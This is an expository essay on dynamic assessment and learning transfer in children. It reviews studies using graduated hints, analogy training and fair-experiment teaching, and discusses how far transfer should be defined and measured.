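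Bringing learners to equal performance also means giving them unequal help. Ruth needed 31 hints to reach the criterion and Tess needed 12, and many of Ruth's would have stated the rule outright. Hearing a rule stated tends to help people transfer it, so the procedure gives slow learners some advantage in the transfer phase. The extra teaching therefore can't explain why they often still transfer less.

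### What the Illinois studies found

*Breakdowns in Flexible Use of Information* (Campione, Brown, Ferrara and colleagues, 1985) used the method to compare children with and without mild intellectual disabilities. The two groups had the same mental age, meaning they did about equally well on an intelligence test, although the children with disabilities were older. Both groups worked on matrix problems, which involve finding the missing figure in a grid of shapes. They needed similar amounts of help to learn the rules. After that, the children with disabilities needed more help, and the difference grew as the problems became less like the practised ones.

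Nothing in the learning phase would have predicted this result. That also counts somewhat against the simple explanation that the children without disabilities already knew the rules. If most of them had, they should have reached the criterion with fewer hints.

*Children's Learning and Transfer of Inductive Reasoning Rules* (Ferrara, Brown and Campione, 1986) used letter series to study third and fifth graders of average and high IQ. Children with higher IQs tended to need fewer hints, and again the advantage was larger on the more distant problems. But IQ was far from a perfect predictor of how many hints a child needed, and some children learned slowly but transferred widely, like Ruth.

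Counting hints may give a teacher information that an ordinary test doesn't. In *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System*, Feng and Heffernan report that the Illinois group found a correlation of 0.45 between children's gains from pretest to post-test and an ordinary ability score, and 0.60 between those gains and the dynamic score. Squaring these correlations shows that the ordinary score accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in gains and the dynamic score for about 36 per cent.

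Hints take time, so a fairer comparison would give the ordinary test the same number of minutes. Feng and Heffernan did roughly this, using 40 minutes of records per student from a computer mathematics tutor. In the first of the two school years they studied, a model based only on right and wrong answers accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in state test scores. A model that included help and speed accounted for 24 per cent, even though its data covered only half as many main problems per student. When they tested the models on students whose data had been held back, the second model's advantage was small and only marginally significant.

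Ferrara's dissertation, supervised by Brown, applied the method to kindergarteners doing addition. Transfer efficiency predicted *residual gain* very well, meaning the part of a child's improvement that the starting score doesn't predict. If children who start with four problems right usually finish with nine, a child who goes from four to eleven has a residual gain of two.

Transfer efficiency explained a further 32 per cent of the variation, which is impressive because the analysis credited IQ and counting knowledge with everything they shared with transfer efficiency. That 32 per cent was about half of what IQ and counting knowledge had left unexplained. The hints cannot have produced the correlation by teaching the children, because children who got more hints on the transfer problems improved less.

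A less impressive reason to expect a strong correlation is that the gain was itself partly a measure of transfer. The children learned only some of the target problems with hints, but the post-test measured improvement on the target problems generally, so part of the gain came from problems they had not practised. It isn't very surprising that one measure of transfer on addition problems predicts another better than an IQ test does.

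### Was the rule new to the child?

Ferrara concludes that children differ in how flexibly they can apply prior knowledge, and that this matters a great deal for how well they respond to teaching. This study and the other Illinois studies treat efficient transfer as a characteristic of the learner, somewhat like IQ. They don't establish whether the rule a child transferred was new to the child.

The record of hints on each series is better evidence than the total of whether help revealed an ability or built it. Suppose one child needs a single "have another look" on the first series and no hints after that, while another needs all five hints on the first series, four on the second, then two, one and none. The first child very probably had the ability already. The second kept failing even as the examiner explained more, then gradually stopped needing the explanations, as one would expect of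 a child learning a rule.

The early part of the learning phase is in effect a pretest with prompts. If a child still fails after being asked "could there be two patterns here, taking turns?", then a fairly strong reminder isn't enough for that child. This comes close to the measurement of best performance that the study of the nine-year-olds lacks.

It also makes Ruth's case the most informative of the three invented ones. Her 31 hints, if many of them were explicit, are good evidence that she couldn't continue a series like this before the lesson. Her later results show that she can now use the rule widely, so the help most likely built the ability. The rule may well have been new to Omar too, but he used it only on problems close to the practised ones. Tess had the best results overall but is the hardest to judge, because her low hint counts could mean either that she half knew the rule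 at the start or that she learns quickly.

None of this is conclusive, because a shy child, or one who has misunderstood the task, can also fail through several hints and then suddenly do well. Still, a record of which hint worked on which problem gives an examiner some evidence about whether help revealed the ability or built it, which the total alone can't provide.

### Criticism of the group's idea of transfer

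One objection is that a far problem requires a rule the child hasn't learned, so a child who knows only what the lesson taught can't solve it without help. If Omar needs ten hints on the far series, he may be using everything he learned about alternating runs but not know that a run can go backwards until the hints teach him. On this reading, the far score measures how quickly he learns the next rule, and it's misleading to call a high hint count a failure to transfer the first one.

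Brown and colleagues had already accepted this description but denied that it is a problem. They argue that learning something new is a kind of transfer because people have to draw on what they know to do it. They distinguish a static approach to transfer, which focuses on what someone can do now, from a dynamic one, which focuses on what someone can learn to do.

The psychologist John Bransford and his co-authors use his own learning as an example. Bransford decided to learn an unfamiliar area of physics and kept a log. He would have done worse on a physics test than a student who had struggled through one course. But he knew how to recognise a text that was too advanced, how to take example problems out of their chapters and shuffle them, and how to tell whether a physicist's answer to a question had made sense. These skills carried over from psychology to physics, and only a test that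 gave him a chance to learn could have detected them.

The reply works for measuring how good somebody is at learning, but less well for judging what a particular lesson did, because Bransford's skills had nothing to do with any lesson in physics. A child with similar skills would need few hints on the far series whether or not the practice had helped. So although the dynamic approach makes the hint count a better measure of the learner, it makes it harder to tell from that count what carried over from the practised problems.

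Brown and colleagues had already raised a difficulty that applies to the 1984 definitions. Researchers have often assumed, following Thorndike and Woodworth in 1901, that learning transfers between two tasks to the extent that they share identical elements. The Danish philosopher Harald Høffding had argued in 1892 that transfer depends on whether the learner sees the similarity. Beginners often sort problems by key words, while experts sort the same problems by their underlying principle. The 1984 definitions count shared rules, which gives the distance between two problems for someone who has analysed both. To a six-year-old or a tired ten-year-old, a "near" series with three runs might seem less familiar than a "far" one with two.

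Poehner's main criticism is that the Illinois group appealed to Vygotsky, who wanted to promote children's development, but set out to measure how efficiently children reached an end point the researchers had chosen. Borrowing an image from the Russian psychologist Daniil Elkonin, Poehner compares this to timing a train along a finished track instead of helping to lay new track. The criticism fairly describes the hint counts but leaves out the group's teaching. Palincsar and Brown (1981) taught students to summarise what they were reading, ask questions about it and predict what would come next. According to Brown and colleagues, comprehension and recall rose by 500 to 600 per cent on laboratory measures, and the improvement extended to passages the students read on their own.

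The examiner is ready to help throughout the transfer phase, so the children never have to manage the new problems alone. Poehner approves of this, but it makes their unaided ability hard to judge. The final phase of Ferrara's study had no hints, but it covered only the original kind of addition. Testing whether the children could solve the transfer problems by themselves would require setting those problems again without hints.

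## What have later studies found when the hints are withdrawn?

The Illinois group left hints available on its transfer problems. Psychologists at Leiden University in the Netherlands have since run studies in which children take the final tests without help, and a second group never gets hints. Most of these studies use analogies. For example, a child sees that a small red dog becomes a large red dog, then sees a small blue cat and has to work out that a large blue cat comes next.

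### Hints or practice?

In *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, Vogelaar, Sweijen and Resing (2019) tested 74 children aged seven and eight on analogies made of geometric shapes. Thirty-six of the children worked through twelve analogies with graduated prompts over two training sessions, while the other 38 spent about the same time on mazes and join-the-dots puzzles. All the children then took a twenty-item test on their own, and the trained children had improved more since the pretest.

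The final test used new problems of the practised kind, so it tested maintenance, not transfer. Even so, it makes it unlikely that the hints had merely supplied the answers during training. But the trained children had also worked on twelve more analogies than the untrained children, and Vogelaar and colleagues accept that some of the improvement may have come from practice. The correlations between scores on the two tests suggest that the training did more than make the problems familiar. The correlation was 0.84 among the untrained children, who stayed in much the same order, but only 0.53 among the trained children. Some of the trained children probably gained much more from the sessions than others, though this could also happen with plain practice.

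The study also compared 31 gifted children (in the top tenth on a standard reasoning test) with 43 of average ability. The gifted children scored higher overall and needed fewer of the hints that explained a particular problem, but both groups improved by about the same amount. So children who need fewer hints don't necessarily improve more. Perhaps the gifted children already knew more of the method at the start. The groups were too small, though, to rule out a moderate difference in improvement.

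Separating the effect of hints from that of practice requires a comparison group that works on the same kind of problem without hints. *Puzzling with potential* (Stevenson, 2012) reports such a comparison with 64 seven- and eight-year-olds. Half worked through eight analogies with up to five prompts on each, building their answers out of animal cards, while the other half practised without feedback. On an unaided test of animal analogies about a week later, the prompted children had improved more, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). This result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, meaning that if hints were no better than practice, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty. In a larger study from the same thesis, with 252 children aged five to nine, graduated prompts led to more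 improvement than feedback did. I think the advantage of hints on this kind of problem is probably real but modest.

The evidence from adults is weaker. In *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample*, Hendriks, Vogelaar and colleagues (2025) gave 40 psychiatric patients a shortened computer version of the shape analogies. Everyone took two ten-item tests. Between the tests, one group did six analogies with hints, another did the same six without hints, and the third did none.

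| Between the tests | Patients | First test | Second test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six analogies with hints | 14 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Six analogies without hints | 15 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| No analogies | 11 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.2 |

The hints probably don't explain all of the doubling in scores in the first row, because patients who only took the test twice made about three-fifths of the same gain. The differences in gain between the groups were not statistically significant, though with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. On the other hand, the hinted group started lowest, so it had the most room to improve.

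### When the task changes

The children in Stevenson's study also did three other tasks without help. In the first two, they worked on analogies made of geometric shapes and on series to continue. In the third, the reversal task, the child took the examiner's role, making up an analogy with the animal cards and teaching the examiner how to solve it.

The hinted children lost their advantage on the first two tasks. Even on the shape analogies, which need the same reasoning as the animal ones, the two groups changed by almost exactly the same amount. On the reversal task, children earned a point for each change they had built into a correct analogy, up to six, and nothing for an incorrect one. The hinted children averaged 2.5 points and the others 1.7. Stevenson's analysis of the three tasks together found no reliable effect of the hints. But a study of 64 children would miss a real difference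 of this size more often than not, so the reversal result is better treated as inconclusive than as a failure to transfer.

Children who scored higher on analogies before any training made up more complex ones for the examiner in the reversal task. If Stevenson had tested only children who received hints, readers could easily have credited the hints when some of those children taught the examiner a clever analogy. Stevenson also describes a 2010 study by Tunteler and Resing in which eight-year-olds who did well on shape analogies improved more than others on verbal ones, whether or not they had received training. In both studies, performance on the new task seems to have depended more on the ability children already had than on the help.

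Stevenson suggests that the pretests may have hindered the children, since a child who practises a wrong method on a pretest may go on using it. It might therefore be better not to pretest the transfer tasks. Without those pretests, researchers could still compare two randomly assigned groups, but they would not know whether a particular child could already do the transfer task before getting help.

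Eight analogies is also very little training. Stevenson points to studies with longer training that found more transfer. In one, by Harpaz-Itay and colleagues (2006), twelve-year-olds who learned to solve verbal analogies also improved on geometric and numerical ones, especially if they had learned by constructing analogies.

Tzuriel (2024), in *Analogical thinking modifiability and math processing strategy*, found that one hour of teaching on analogies transferred to a more distant task, mathematics. A teacher helped 24 second graders in Israel with twelve picture analogies, while another 24 practised the same twelve without help. On an unaided analogy test, the taught children's average rose from 4.6 to 7.0 out of 12, and the others' from 5.3 to 5.4. The children also took a mathematics test before and after, with no mathematics teaching in between. They earned one point for each correct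 answer and another for explaining an efficient way to reach it. In one problem, they had to use 19 + 34 = 53 to find 29 + 24 without calculating. The taught children's average rose from 12.5 to 15.3 out of 20, and the others' from 12.0 to 12.8.

The difference in improvement was statistically significant for both answers and explanations, but it comes from ten problems and 48 children, and Tzuriel didn't test whether it lasted. There is also some doubt about what carried over. The teachers showed the children how to solve analogies, but also taught them not to rush, to compare the options and to say what answer they expected before choosing. These habits help with almost any test, and Tzuriel acknowledges that the study can't separate their effect from that of learning to solve analogies.

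An hour of picture puzzles contains no arithmetic, so it can hardly have built the arithmetic these children used. More likely, the teaching built or strengthened some general habits, and those habits revealed arithmetic the children already had. This is again the argument from small hints and wide transfer, which seems strong here.

Stevenson found no transfer from animal analogies to shape analogies, while Tzuriel found transfer from picture analogies to mathematics. The difference is puzzling because the children were of similar ages and both comparison groups practised. Stevenson's prompts even included a card telling children to look closely and check their work. Tzuriel's teaching may have been richer, since it came from experienced teachers and didn't depend on a child making a mistake first. But with samples this small, chance could explain much of the difference.

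### Teaching something that nobody has taught yet

Using content that children of that age have not met in school also makes it less likely that they already had the ability. In *Dynamic assessment of algebraic learning in predicting third graders' development of mathematical problem solving*, Fuchs, Compton and colleagues (2008) taught 122 third graders some simple algebra and measured how much help each child needed. The children then had 16 weeks of lessons on word problems, with either a specially designed programme or the usual teaching.

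The transfer measure was a later set of word problems, some close to the lessons and others less so. For the close problems, the lessons a child had received were enough to account for the results. For the more distant ones, the algebra score helped predict a child's results, along with language and earlier mathematical skill. The study therefore measures how well a child's response to help predicts later learning. The comparison between the two kinds of lesson doesn't show what the algebra teaching itself contributed.

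When a test uses untaught content, a child who needs a hint is unlikely to have just forgotten a school lesson. The child may still have the ability before getting any help, though. Suppose a third grader can't solve x + 5 = 11 until the examiner explains that x stands for a missing number. If the child has been filling in the box in □ + 5 = 11 since first grade, the child learned the notation from the hint but could already find the number. An equation with two unknowns is a safer choice, because fewer children will have met the same problem in another form.

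An examiner could check for this by first asking the question in words: "I'm thinking of a number. When I add five, I get eleven. What is it?" A child who answers correctly but fails the equation is missing the notation. If the child fails both, and then learns to solve both, there is a much better case that the help built an ability. (Some children will still have learned a little algebra from a parent or an older sister, which is another reason to test them before the help.)

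### Harder tasks with the helper still there

Researchers in language teaching usually call transfer *transcendence*, a term from the Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein. Mehri Kamrood, Davoudi and colleagues explain in *Transcendence of Learning in an Online Computerized Dynamic Test of English Listening* that the helper looks beyond the current problem and tries to teach the child general rules for newer and more demanding ones.

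In *Beyond the test*, Poehner (2007) tested transfer in advanced learners of French, who first told stories aloud with support from a mediator, a teacher who helps during the assessment. They then moved on to harder tasks, which Mehri Kamrood and colleagues describe as recounting a video clip that needed more specialised vocabulary and then working from a literary text. Of two learners who had done equally well in the original sessions, one coped with the new tasks and extended what she had learned to related features of French that the sessions hadn't covered, while the other's earlier difficulties came back.

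The mediator kept helping during these tasks because Poehner rejects the usual view that independent performance is the best measure of ability. This makes a relapse more informative than a success, which may be partly due to the helper. If someone's old mistakes return even with a helper present, the earlier improvement was fragile.

Another problem with using harder tasks to measure transfer is that a difficult task isn't necessarily far from what the learner practised. Adding 38 and 47 with tokens would be hard for Nina, but she would need only the method she had practised. Finding how many ducks arrived when three became seven involves smaller numbers but a different method. If she failed the first problem, we shouldn't conclude that her learning was narrow. In Ableeva's 2010 study of French listening, the near task was a television documentary and the far task a radio commercial, and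 not every learner managed them. Many people find a radio commercial in a foreign language difficult, so failure on that task may reflect its difficulty rather than its distance from what was practised.

Stevenson's design avoids most of this problem. Both groups did the same shape analogies, so these were equally hard for children who had received hints and children who had not. Without a comparison group, a change in scores could come from the difficulty of the new task, its distance from the old one, or practice in between.

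In their own study, Mehri Kamrood and colleagues gave 43 Iranian university students a computer test of English listening, with no comparison group. The students answered 19 questions and then six harder ones, with hints available throughout. A correct answer on the first try earned four points. Each hint took off one point, and the fourth hint gave the answer. The students earned 74.9 per cent of the possible points on the first part and 74.5 per cent on the harder part, which is about one hint per question on each.

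The students kept up their scores on harder material, and the researchers take this as a sign that they transferred what they had learned. The researchers may be right, but the students may also have got used to the voices, the format or the style of the hints. The researchers could have checked for this by giving the harder questions first to another group.

The averages also conceal some differences between types of question.

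| Type of question | First part | Harder part |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 69% | 59% |
| Inference | 66% | 74% |
| Facts | 80% | 82% |
| Idioms | 78% | 77% |
| Main point | 76% | 76% |
| Speaker's purpose | 78% | 77% |

Mehri Kamrood and colleagues suggest that inference strategies carried over, while a few hints couldn't give anyone a larger vocabulary. This is plausible, but the harder part had only one question of each type, so the fall in vocabulary scores may just mean that the last vocabulary question used an obscure word.

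The same caution applies to individuals. Two students each earned 58 per cent on the first part, then 54 and 75 per cent on the harder one. The first had earned 83 per cent on the earlier questions about facts but no points for the harder one. The researchers mention guessing and lapses of attention as possible reasons.

Under this scoring system, a student who guessed at random among the five options, without repeating a wrong one, would earn on average two of the four points per question. On six questions, such a student would typically score between 9 and 15 out of 24. The first student scored 13 and the second 18. The difference might reflect how well each could use what the hints had taught, but six questions are too few to tell.

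The researchers also calculated a *learning potential score*, which adds a student's improvement with hints to the student's score with hints. It correlated at 0.54 with the score on the harder questions, and they suggest that it can predict future learning. But the score with hints also measures listening, in the same way and during the same test. Even if nobody had learned anything, good listeners would tend to do well on both parts, which would produce some correlation.

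### Tests with no unaided part

Dynamic tests take a long time, which tempts researchers to shorten them. Some patients in the study by Hendriks and colleagues needed up to two and a half hours, and two gave up. One solution is to keep only the training, without a separate pretest or post-test, as Veerbeek and Vogelaar (2025) do.

A training-only test still records which hints each person needed, and people normally try each problem before getting a hint. But each new attempt comes shortly after help with a similar problem, so a person who needs fewer and fewer hints may only be imitating the last solution. Without a later test, nobody can tell whether the improvement would last once the hints stopped or extend to a different kind of problem. There is also no gain to compare with the gain from practice alone, and that comparison made a large difference to the conclusion about the psychiatric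 patients.

The order of the problems can make the number of hints even harder to interpret. If the problems get harder, a person may learn a great deal and still need two hints on each one, while if they get easier, the number of hints will fall even if the person learns nothing. Varying the order across people would help, but it wouldn't replace a test without hints.

Training records can also be wrong. In the study by Hendriks and colleagues, the software had trouble recognising the shapes people put in the answer box, and gave six of the 14 patients in the training group too many hints. The researchers discarded the hint counts but still had the unaided tests, without which they would have had very little usable data.

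Some studies give an unaided pretest and then offer help on the same questions. In *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence*, a study of English reading, students answered five multiple-choice questions about a passage, then retried the ones they had got wrong with a series of prompts. The passage stayed on the screen. A correct answer on the second try means either that a prompt helped with that question or that the student had one fewer option to choose from. Testing whether the prompts improved the student's reading would require a new passage and no prompts.

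### Do the gains reach the classroom?

Even an unaided test in a quiet room with a psychologist is quite different from a school lesson. In *Dynamic assessment: a case of unfulfilled potential?*, Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) reviewed the field's contribution to education and found it disappointing. Their criticism comes from within the field, since Resing supervised Stevenson's thesis and co-authored the study of gifted children.

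They argue in part that training general mental processes, such as working memory, often improves performance on laboratory tasks but tends not to improve schoolwork. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use dynamic assessment to find a weak process, repair it and so raise a child's marks. It isn't direct evidence about the Leiden hints, which weren't designed as treatment. Stevenson describes graduated prompts as producing a temporary improvement, meant to show how a child learns.

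The other part is about missing research. In 2003 Elliott had called for studies of whether dynamic assessments lead to recommendations that teachers use, and whether children then make gains they would probably not have made otherwise. By 2018 the three authors knew of no such published study, and support for dynamic assessment still came mainly from case studies. This leaves open whether it helps in the classroom, but after fifteen years the lack of studies is a fair complaint against people who recommend it to schools.

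One defence of dynamic tests is that they are useful for prediction. The review *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* finds some evidence that the tests predict outcomes, but less evidence that pupils benefit from their use. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann describe an imaginary pupil, Olivia, who is struggling at school although a dynamic assessment finds a lot of untapped potential. If her schooling doesn't change, she will probably go on struggling, and the prediction will look wrong. A defender can fairly say that the school failed to act on the result, but then needs to show that the school could have done something useful with it. Elliott had asked for studies of this kind.

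Other defenders argue that teachers need to know why a child is failing. The review quotes Reynolds and Shaywitz, who warn that without an assessment of mental processes, schools will treat all struggling readers as if they had the same problem. It contrasts this with the view of Jack Fletcher, a critic of such assessments, who thinks the best evidence for tailoring lessons comes from measuring academic skills directly.

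Some dynamic testers have replaced puzzles with reading and mathematics. In *Evaluating the Benefits of Dynamic Testing of Arithmetic Skills*, Gabriel, Mähler and colleagues developed a dynamic arithmetic test for low-achieving third graders to help plan individual support. If a child keeps needing the same hint about carrying, the teacher knows what to work on next, without assuming that skill with animal cards transfers to sums. The disadvantage is that these children have already had arithmetic lessons, so a hint that works may have taught them how to carry or reminded them of something they learned last year. The examiner will find it harder to tell which than with algebra they had never been taught.

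## How different must a new task be to count as far transfer?

The Illinois group counted a letter series as far transfer if it needed a new rule, even in the same room on the same day. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann asked about much more distant transfer, whether children's gains reach the classroom. A child could work out the new rule and still do no better in class, so "far transfer" means little unless the tester explains what has changed.

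If the new task is too close to the practised one, a memorised procedure is enough to pass it. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) gives the example of a student who practised remembering strings of digits until he could repeat very long ones. On any new string of digits, he would have seemed to have an exceptional memory. When the researchers tested him with letters instead, he could again remember only about seven.

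If the new task is too different from the original, someone who has the ability may fail it for other reasons. Suppose an examiner tests Nina's adding by sending her into a shop to find out whether she has enough money for an apple and a bun. She may fail because she doesn't know what the coins are worth, in which case the examiner learns nothing about her adding.

### Identical elements or general principles?

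Around 1900, many teachers believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). In one experiment, participants practised marking every word that contained both an *e* and an *s*. Once they were much faster, the psychologists checked whether the participants had also improved at marking other kinds of words.

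In the first article of the series, which covers six people, Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that getting better at one task doesn't necessarily help with a similar one, and may even make people worse at it. In their view, practice at one task helped with another only where the two shared identical elements, meaning specific facts and skills. Learning to add would help with multiplying because multiplying involves a lot of adding, and Latin would help with French because French uses many of the same facts.

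Thorndike and Woodworth studied only six people and had no comparison group that took the tests twice without practising in between. But people tend to do better on a second attempt, so the lack of this group would mostly have made transfer look larger than it was, and doesn't explain why they found so little.

The psychologist Charles Judd thought that people could carry over general principles from one task to another. *Refraction of light in water* (Glessmer, 2016) describes Judd's best-known experiment, from 1908, in which children threw darts at a target under water. Half of them also learned about refraction, the bending of light as it passes between water and air. Both groups did equally well at first, but when Judd changed the depth of the water, the children who had learned about refraction did much better.

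Because of refraction, an underwater target isn't quite where it appears to be. Someone who looks down at an angle of 45 degrees and throws straight at the apparent target will overshoot by about 11 centimetres if the water is 30 centimetres deep, but by only about 4 if it is 10 centimetres deep. A child who practises in the deeper water can learn to aim 11 centimetres short, but doing the same in the shallower water will make the child miss by about 7. A child who knows that the error grows with depth can aim closer to the target.

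A defender of the identical elements account can reply that the principle of refraction is itself an element that the two depths share. The account would then fit Judd's result, but it would also fit almost any other, because a researcher who finds transfer can always look for a shared principle afterwards. The account can make predictions only if researchers list the elements before they test for transfer.

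The dart experiment is also a good model for choosing how different to make the new task. At the practised depth, a memorised correction worked as well as an understood one, so the test could not distinguish them. Changing the depth was enough to distinguish them because the memorised correction depended on it. Judd could have made the task look very different by moving the tank to a gymnasium and painting the target red, but at the same depth the memorised correction would still have worked.

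### Nine dimensions

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that the debate about far transfer made little progress in a century because researchers did not specify in what respects a task was far. They propose nine dimensions, three for the content, or what the person carries over, and six for the context.

| | What the tester asks | Smaller demand or change | Larger demand or change |
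|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | | | |
| Learned skill | How general is the thing learned? | A fixed procedure | A general principle |
| Performance change | What should improve? | Speed or accuracy | The choice of approach |
| Memory demands | How much must the person remember unprompted? | Carry out a method the tester has named | Notice that an old method applies, remember it and carry it out |
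| **Context** | | | |
| Knowledge domain | Is it the same subject? | From one biology problem to another | From biology to economics |
| Physical context | Is it the same place? | From one classroom to another | From school to a laboratory |
| Temporal context | How much later is it? | The same session | Years later |
| Functional context | Does the activity have the same purpose? | From one school exercise to another | From a school exercise to play |
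| Social context | Are other people involved? | Alone both times | Alone, then in a group |
| Modality | Does the task take the same form? | Two multiple-choice tests | A lecture, then a practical task |

The first two rows don't measure distance in the ordinary sense. A principle may be useful in more places than a procedure, so a tester should expect more transfer from a child who has learned a principle. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarises Barnett and Ceci's expectations about content. They expect transfer to be most likely when someone applies a deep general principle to a specific task, when the practised and new tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task demands little of memory.

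Memory demands are easy to overlook. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides the process into recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it and applying it. If the examiner hands Nina a new problem and tells her to do what she did with the ducks, she doesn't have to recognise that the earlier work is relevant. The same written problem is a harder test of transfer without that remark.

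### Two kinds of "far"

In *All Other Things Being Equal*, Chen and Klahr (1999) tested transfer that was far on most of these dimensions. They taught children aged seven to ten to design a fair experiment by changing the thing being tested and keeping everything else the same. For example, to find out whether a steeper ramp makes a ball roll farther, a child should compare a steep ramp with a shallow one, using the same kind of ball, surface and starting distance. The children practised with ramps, springs and objects sinking in water.

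Seven months later, some of them judged 15 experiments in a paper booklet. On one page, they saw two plants and had to decide if comparing them was a good test of whether water matters. The plants got different amounts of water, but also different amounts of plant food and sunlight, so it was a bad test.

The table below compares this study with the far letter series of the Illinois group. Its details of the setting come from Chen and Klahr (2008), *Remote Transfer of Scientific Reasoning- and Problem-Solving Strategies in Children*.

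| | Letter series | Fair experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Rules for continuing a series | A general rule for designing experiments |
| Performance change | Fewer hints needed | More correct judgements |
| Memory demands | Low, because the child has just been doing similar problems | High, because the lesson was seven months ago |
| Knowledge domain | Letter series both times | Ramps, springs and sinking objects, then plants and other topics |
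| Physical context | The same room | A laboratory setting, then the science classroom |
| Temporal context | As little as a few minutes | Seven months |
| Functional context | A test both times | Academic work both times |
| Social context | The same examiner | An experimenter, then the science teacher |
| Modality | Written puzzles both times | Building experiments by hand, then judging them on paper |

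The studies differ on seven of the nine dimensions. They are roughly alike in performance change, since both measure whether answers become more successful, and in functional context. Some of the coding is debatable. For example, a seven-year-old rolling balls down ramps may think of it as play.

It would be convenient to add the nine dimensions up into a single distance, but nobody has found a unit for them. Chen and Klahr acknowledge this and claim only that the order of their own tasks is clear. An order is clear when one task is at least as far as another on every dimension. Suppose Nina could do either the missing-ducks problem this afternoon or the easy apple problem next summer in her grandmother's kitchen. The ducks are farther in the method she needs, and the apples are farther in time, place and company. Neither is farther overall unless somebody decides how many months a new method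 is worth. For this reason, Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate one effect size for all far transfer. (Held-out tasks for language models raise the same difficulty.)

### Transfer after months and years

Chen and Klahr taught children to design fair experiments. Before the teaching, the children did so on 34 per cent of their attempts. Afterwards, they did so on 65 per cent of attempts with the same apparatus, and on 61 and 64 per cent with two new kinds. Children who were not taught, and only answered questions about their experiments, did not improve significantly.

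At one of the two schools, the third and fourth graders in the study, who had all received the teaching by then, took the later booklet, as did classmates who had not taken part. The table gives the percentage of children who judged at least 13 of the 15 experiments correctly. A child who guessed every time would do this about once in 270 tries.

| | Taught seven months earlier | Classmates |
|---|---|---|
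| Third graders | 40% | 22% |
| Fourth graders | 79% | 15% |

Only the fourth graders' advantage was statistically significant. It was large, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The taught children joined the study because their parents answered a letter, so they may already have differed from their classmates.

This is impressive transfer, but the teaching may not have built all of it. About 15 per cent of the children designed only fair experiments from the start. Among those who answered questions without being taught, 63 per cent designed a fair experiment and gave the right reason for it at least once. They then failed to use the method on 68 per cent of their later attempts, compared with 24 per cent for the taught children. Some of them may have worked the method out during the sessions, but the teaching probably still helped in part by getting children to use consistently a method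 they could already use occasionally.

The case that help built an ability is stronger in Klahr and Chen's study of four- and five-year-olds, *Overcoming the Positive-Capture Strategy in Young Children*. A child saw a black drawing of an animal and some closed boxes, each with a marker inside. As the experimenter opened the boxes one by one, the child had to say whether they knew for sure which marker had made the drawing. If one open box holds a black marker and another box is still closed, the right answer is that you would have to guess, since the closed box might hold a black marker too. According to Chen and Klahr, only about 10 per cent of first answers to such problems were correct among four-year-olds, and 15 per cent among five-year-olds. About 80 per cent of the time, the children said they knew. Such a consistent mistake suggests that they were following a wrong rule, as beginners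 did on Siegler's balance scale.

Four- and five-year-olds both improved when the experimenter explained the right answers. Seven months later, the five-year-olds were still quite accurate, but the four-year-olds had fallen almost to where they started. The follow-up used nearly the same task in a similar setting, so the delay alone was enough to keep most of the younger children's improvement from carrying over. Nobody gave the children a reminder, which might have brought back some of the learning.

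In a third study, Chen, Mo and Klahr worked with 110 Chinese children from kindergarten to second grade. In one problem, a fisherman suspects that a big bear has been sinking his boats at night. A big bear could sink any of his three boats, but a small bear could sink only two. To find out whether he is right, the fisherman should leave out only the boat that a small bear couldn't sink. One or two years later, some of the children tried a new version about giraffes taking a gift from a tree.

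Chen and Klahr compare three groups of children who were all in second grade when they were tested. Those tested at the end of the original lessons solved 85 per cent of the problems. Those tested a year later, who had been in first grade during the lessons, solved 58 per cent, and those tested two years later, who had been in kindergarten, solved 38 per cent. Because these were different children, the lower scores don't by themselves show steady forgetting.

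Kindergarteners had learned much less during the lessons. Only about a quarter solved the last problem, compared with nearly two-thirds of first graders. Neither group shows much sign of a decline from where it finished, although all the children had also grown older. The lessons still seem to have mattered. On the first attempt after a year, about a third of the second graders who had taken part found the right test, compared with only a few of their classmates who had not.

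The longest delay comes from research on folk tales. Most Chinese children hear a story about a boy who weighs an elephant without a large enough scale. He puts it in a boat, marks the water level, and replaces the elephant with stones that he can weigh separately. Years later, Chinese students were better than American students at working out how a village chief could measure gold equal in weight to a statue. American students did better on a problem about finding the way out of a cave, which resembles "Hansel and Gretel", and the two groups did equally well on puzzles with no matching tale. A general difference in puzzle-solving skill would not produce that pattern.

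### Does brain training carry over?

The evidence looks very different for programmes meant to improve thinking in general. Many train *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. In the *n-back* task, for example, a person watches a series of letters and presses a key whenever the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Near tasks are usually other tests of memory, and far tasks include reasoning puzzles and schoolwork.

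People get better at the tasks they train on, but sometimes at nothing else. *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training* reports this result for 97 healthy older adults, some of whom trained their working memory and others logic and planning. Near transfer is more common across the field. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses, of which ten found a significant small to moderate effect on near tasks and four found a significant effect on far tasks.

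The benefit of training can drop steeply when the new task is less like the trained one. Bergman Nutley and colleagues gave four-year-olds 25 sessions of training in remembering what they saw and where. *Is Cognitive Training Effective for Improving Executive Functions in Preschoolers?* reports that these children were 0.89 standard deviations ahead of an untrained group on a similar memory task, but 0.16 behind on one measure of reasoning and 0.12 behind on another. They were 0.22 ahead on remembering lists of words. The review counts that as far transfer, whereas *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* describes gains on other, related memory tasks as near transfer. The average for "far transfer" therefore depends partly on which tasks each reviewer counts as far.

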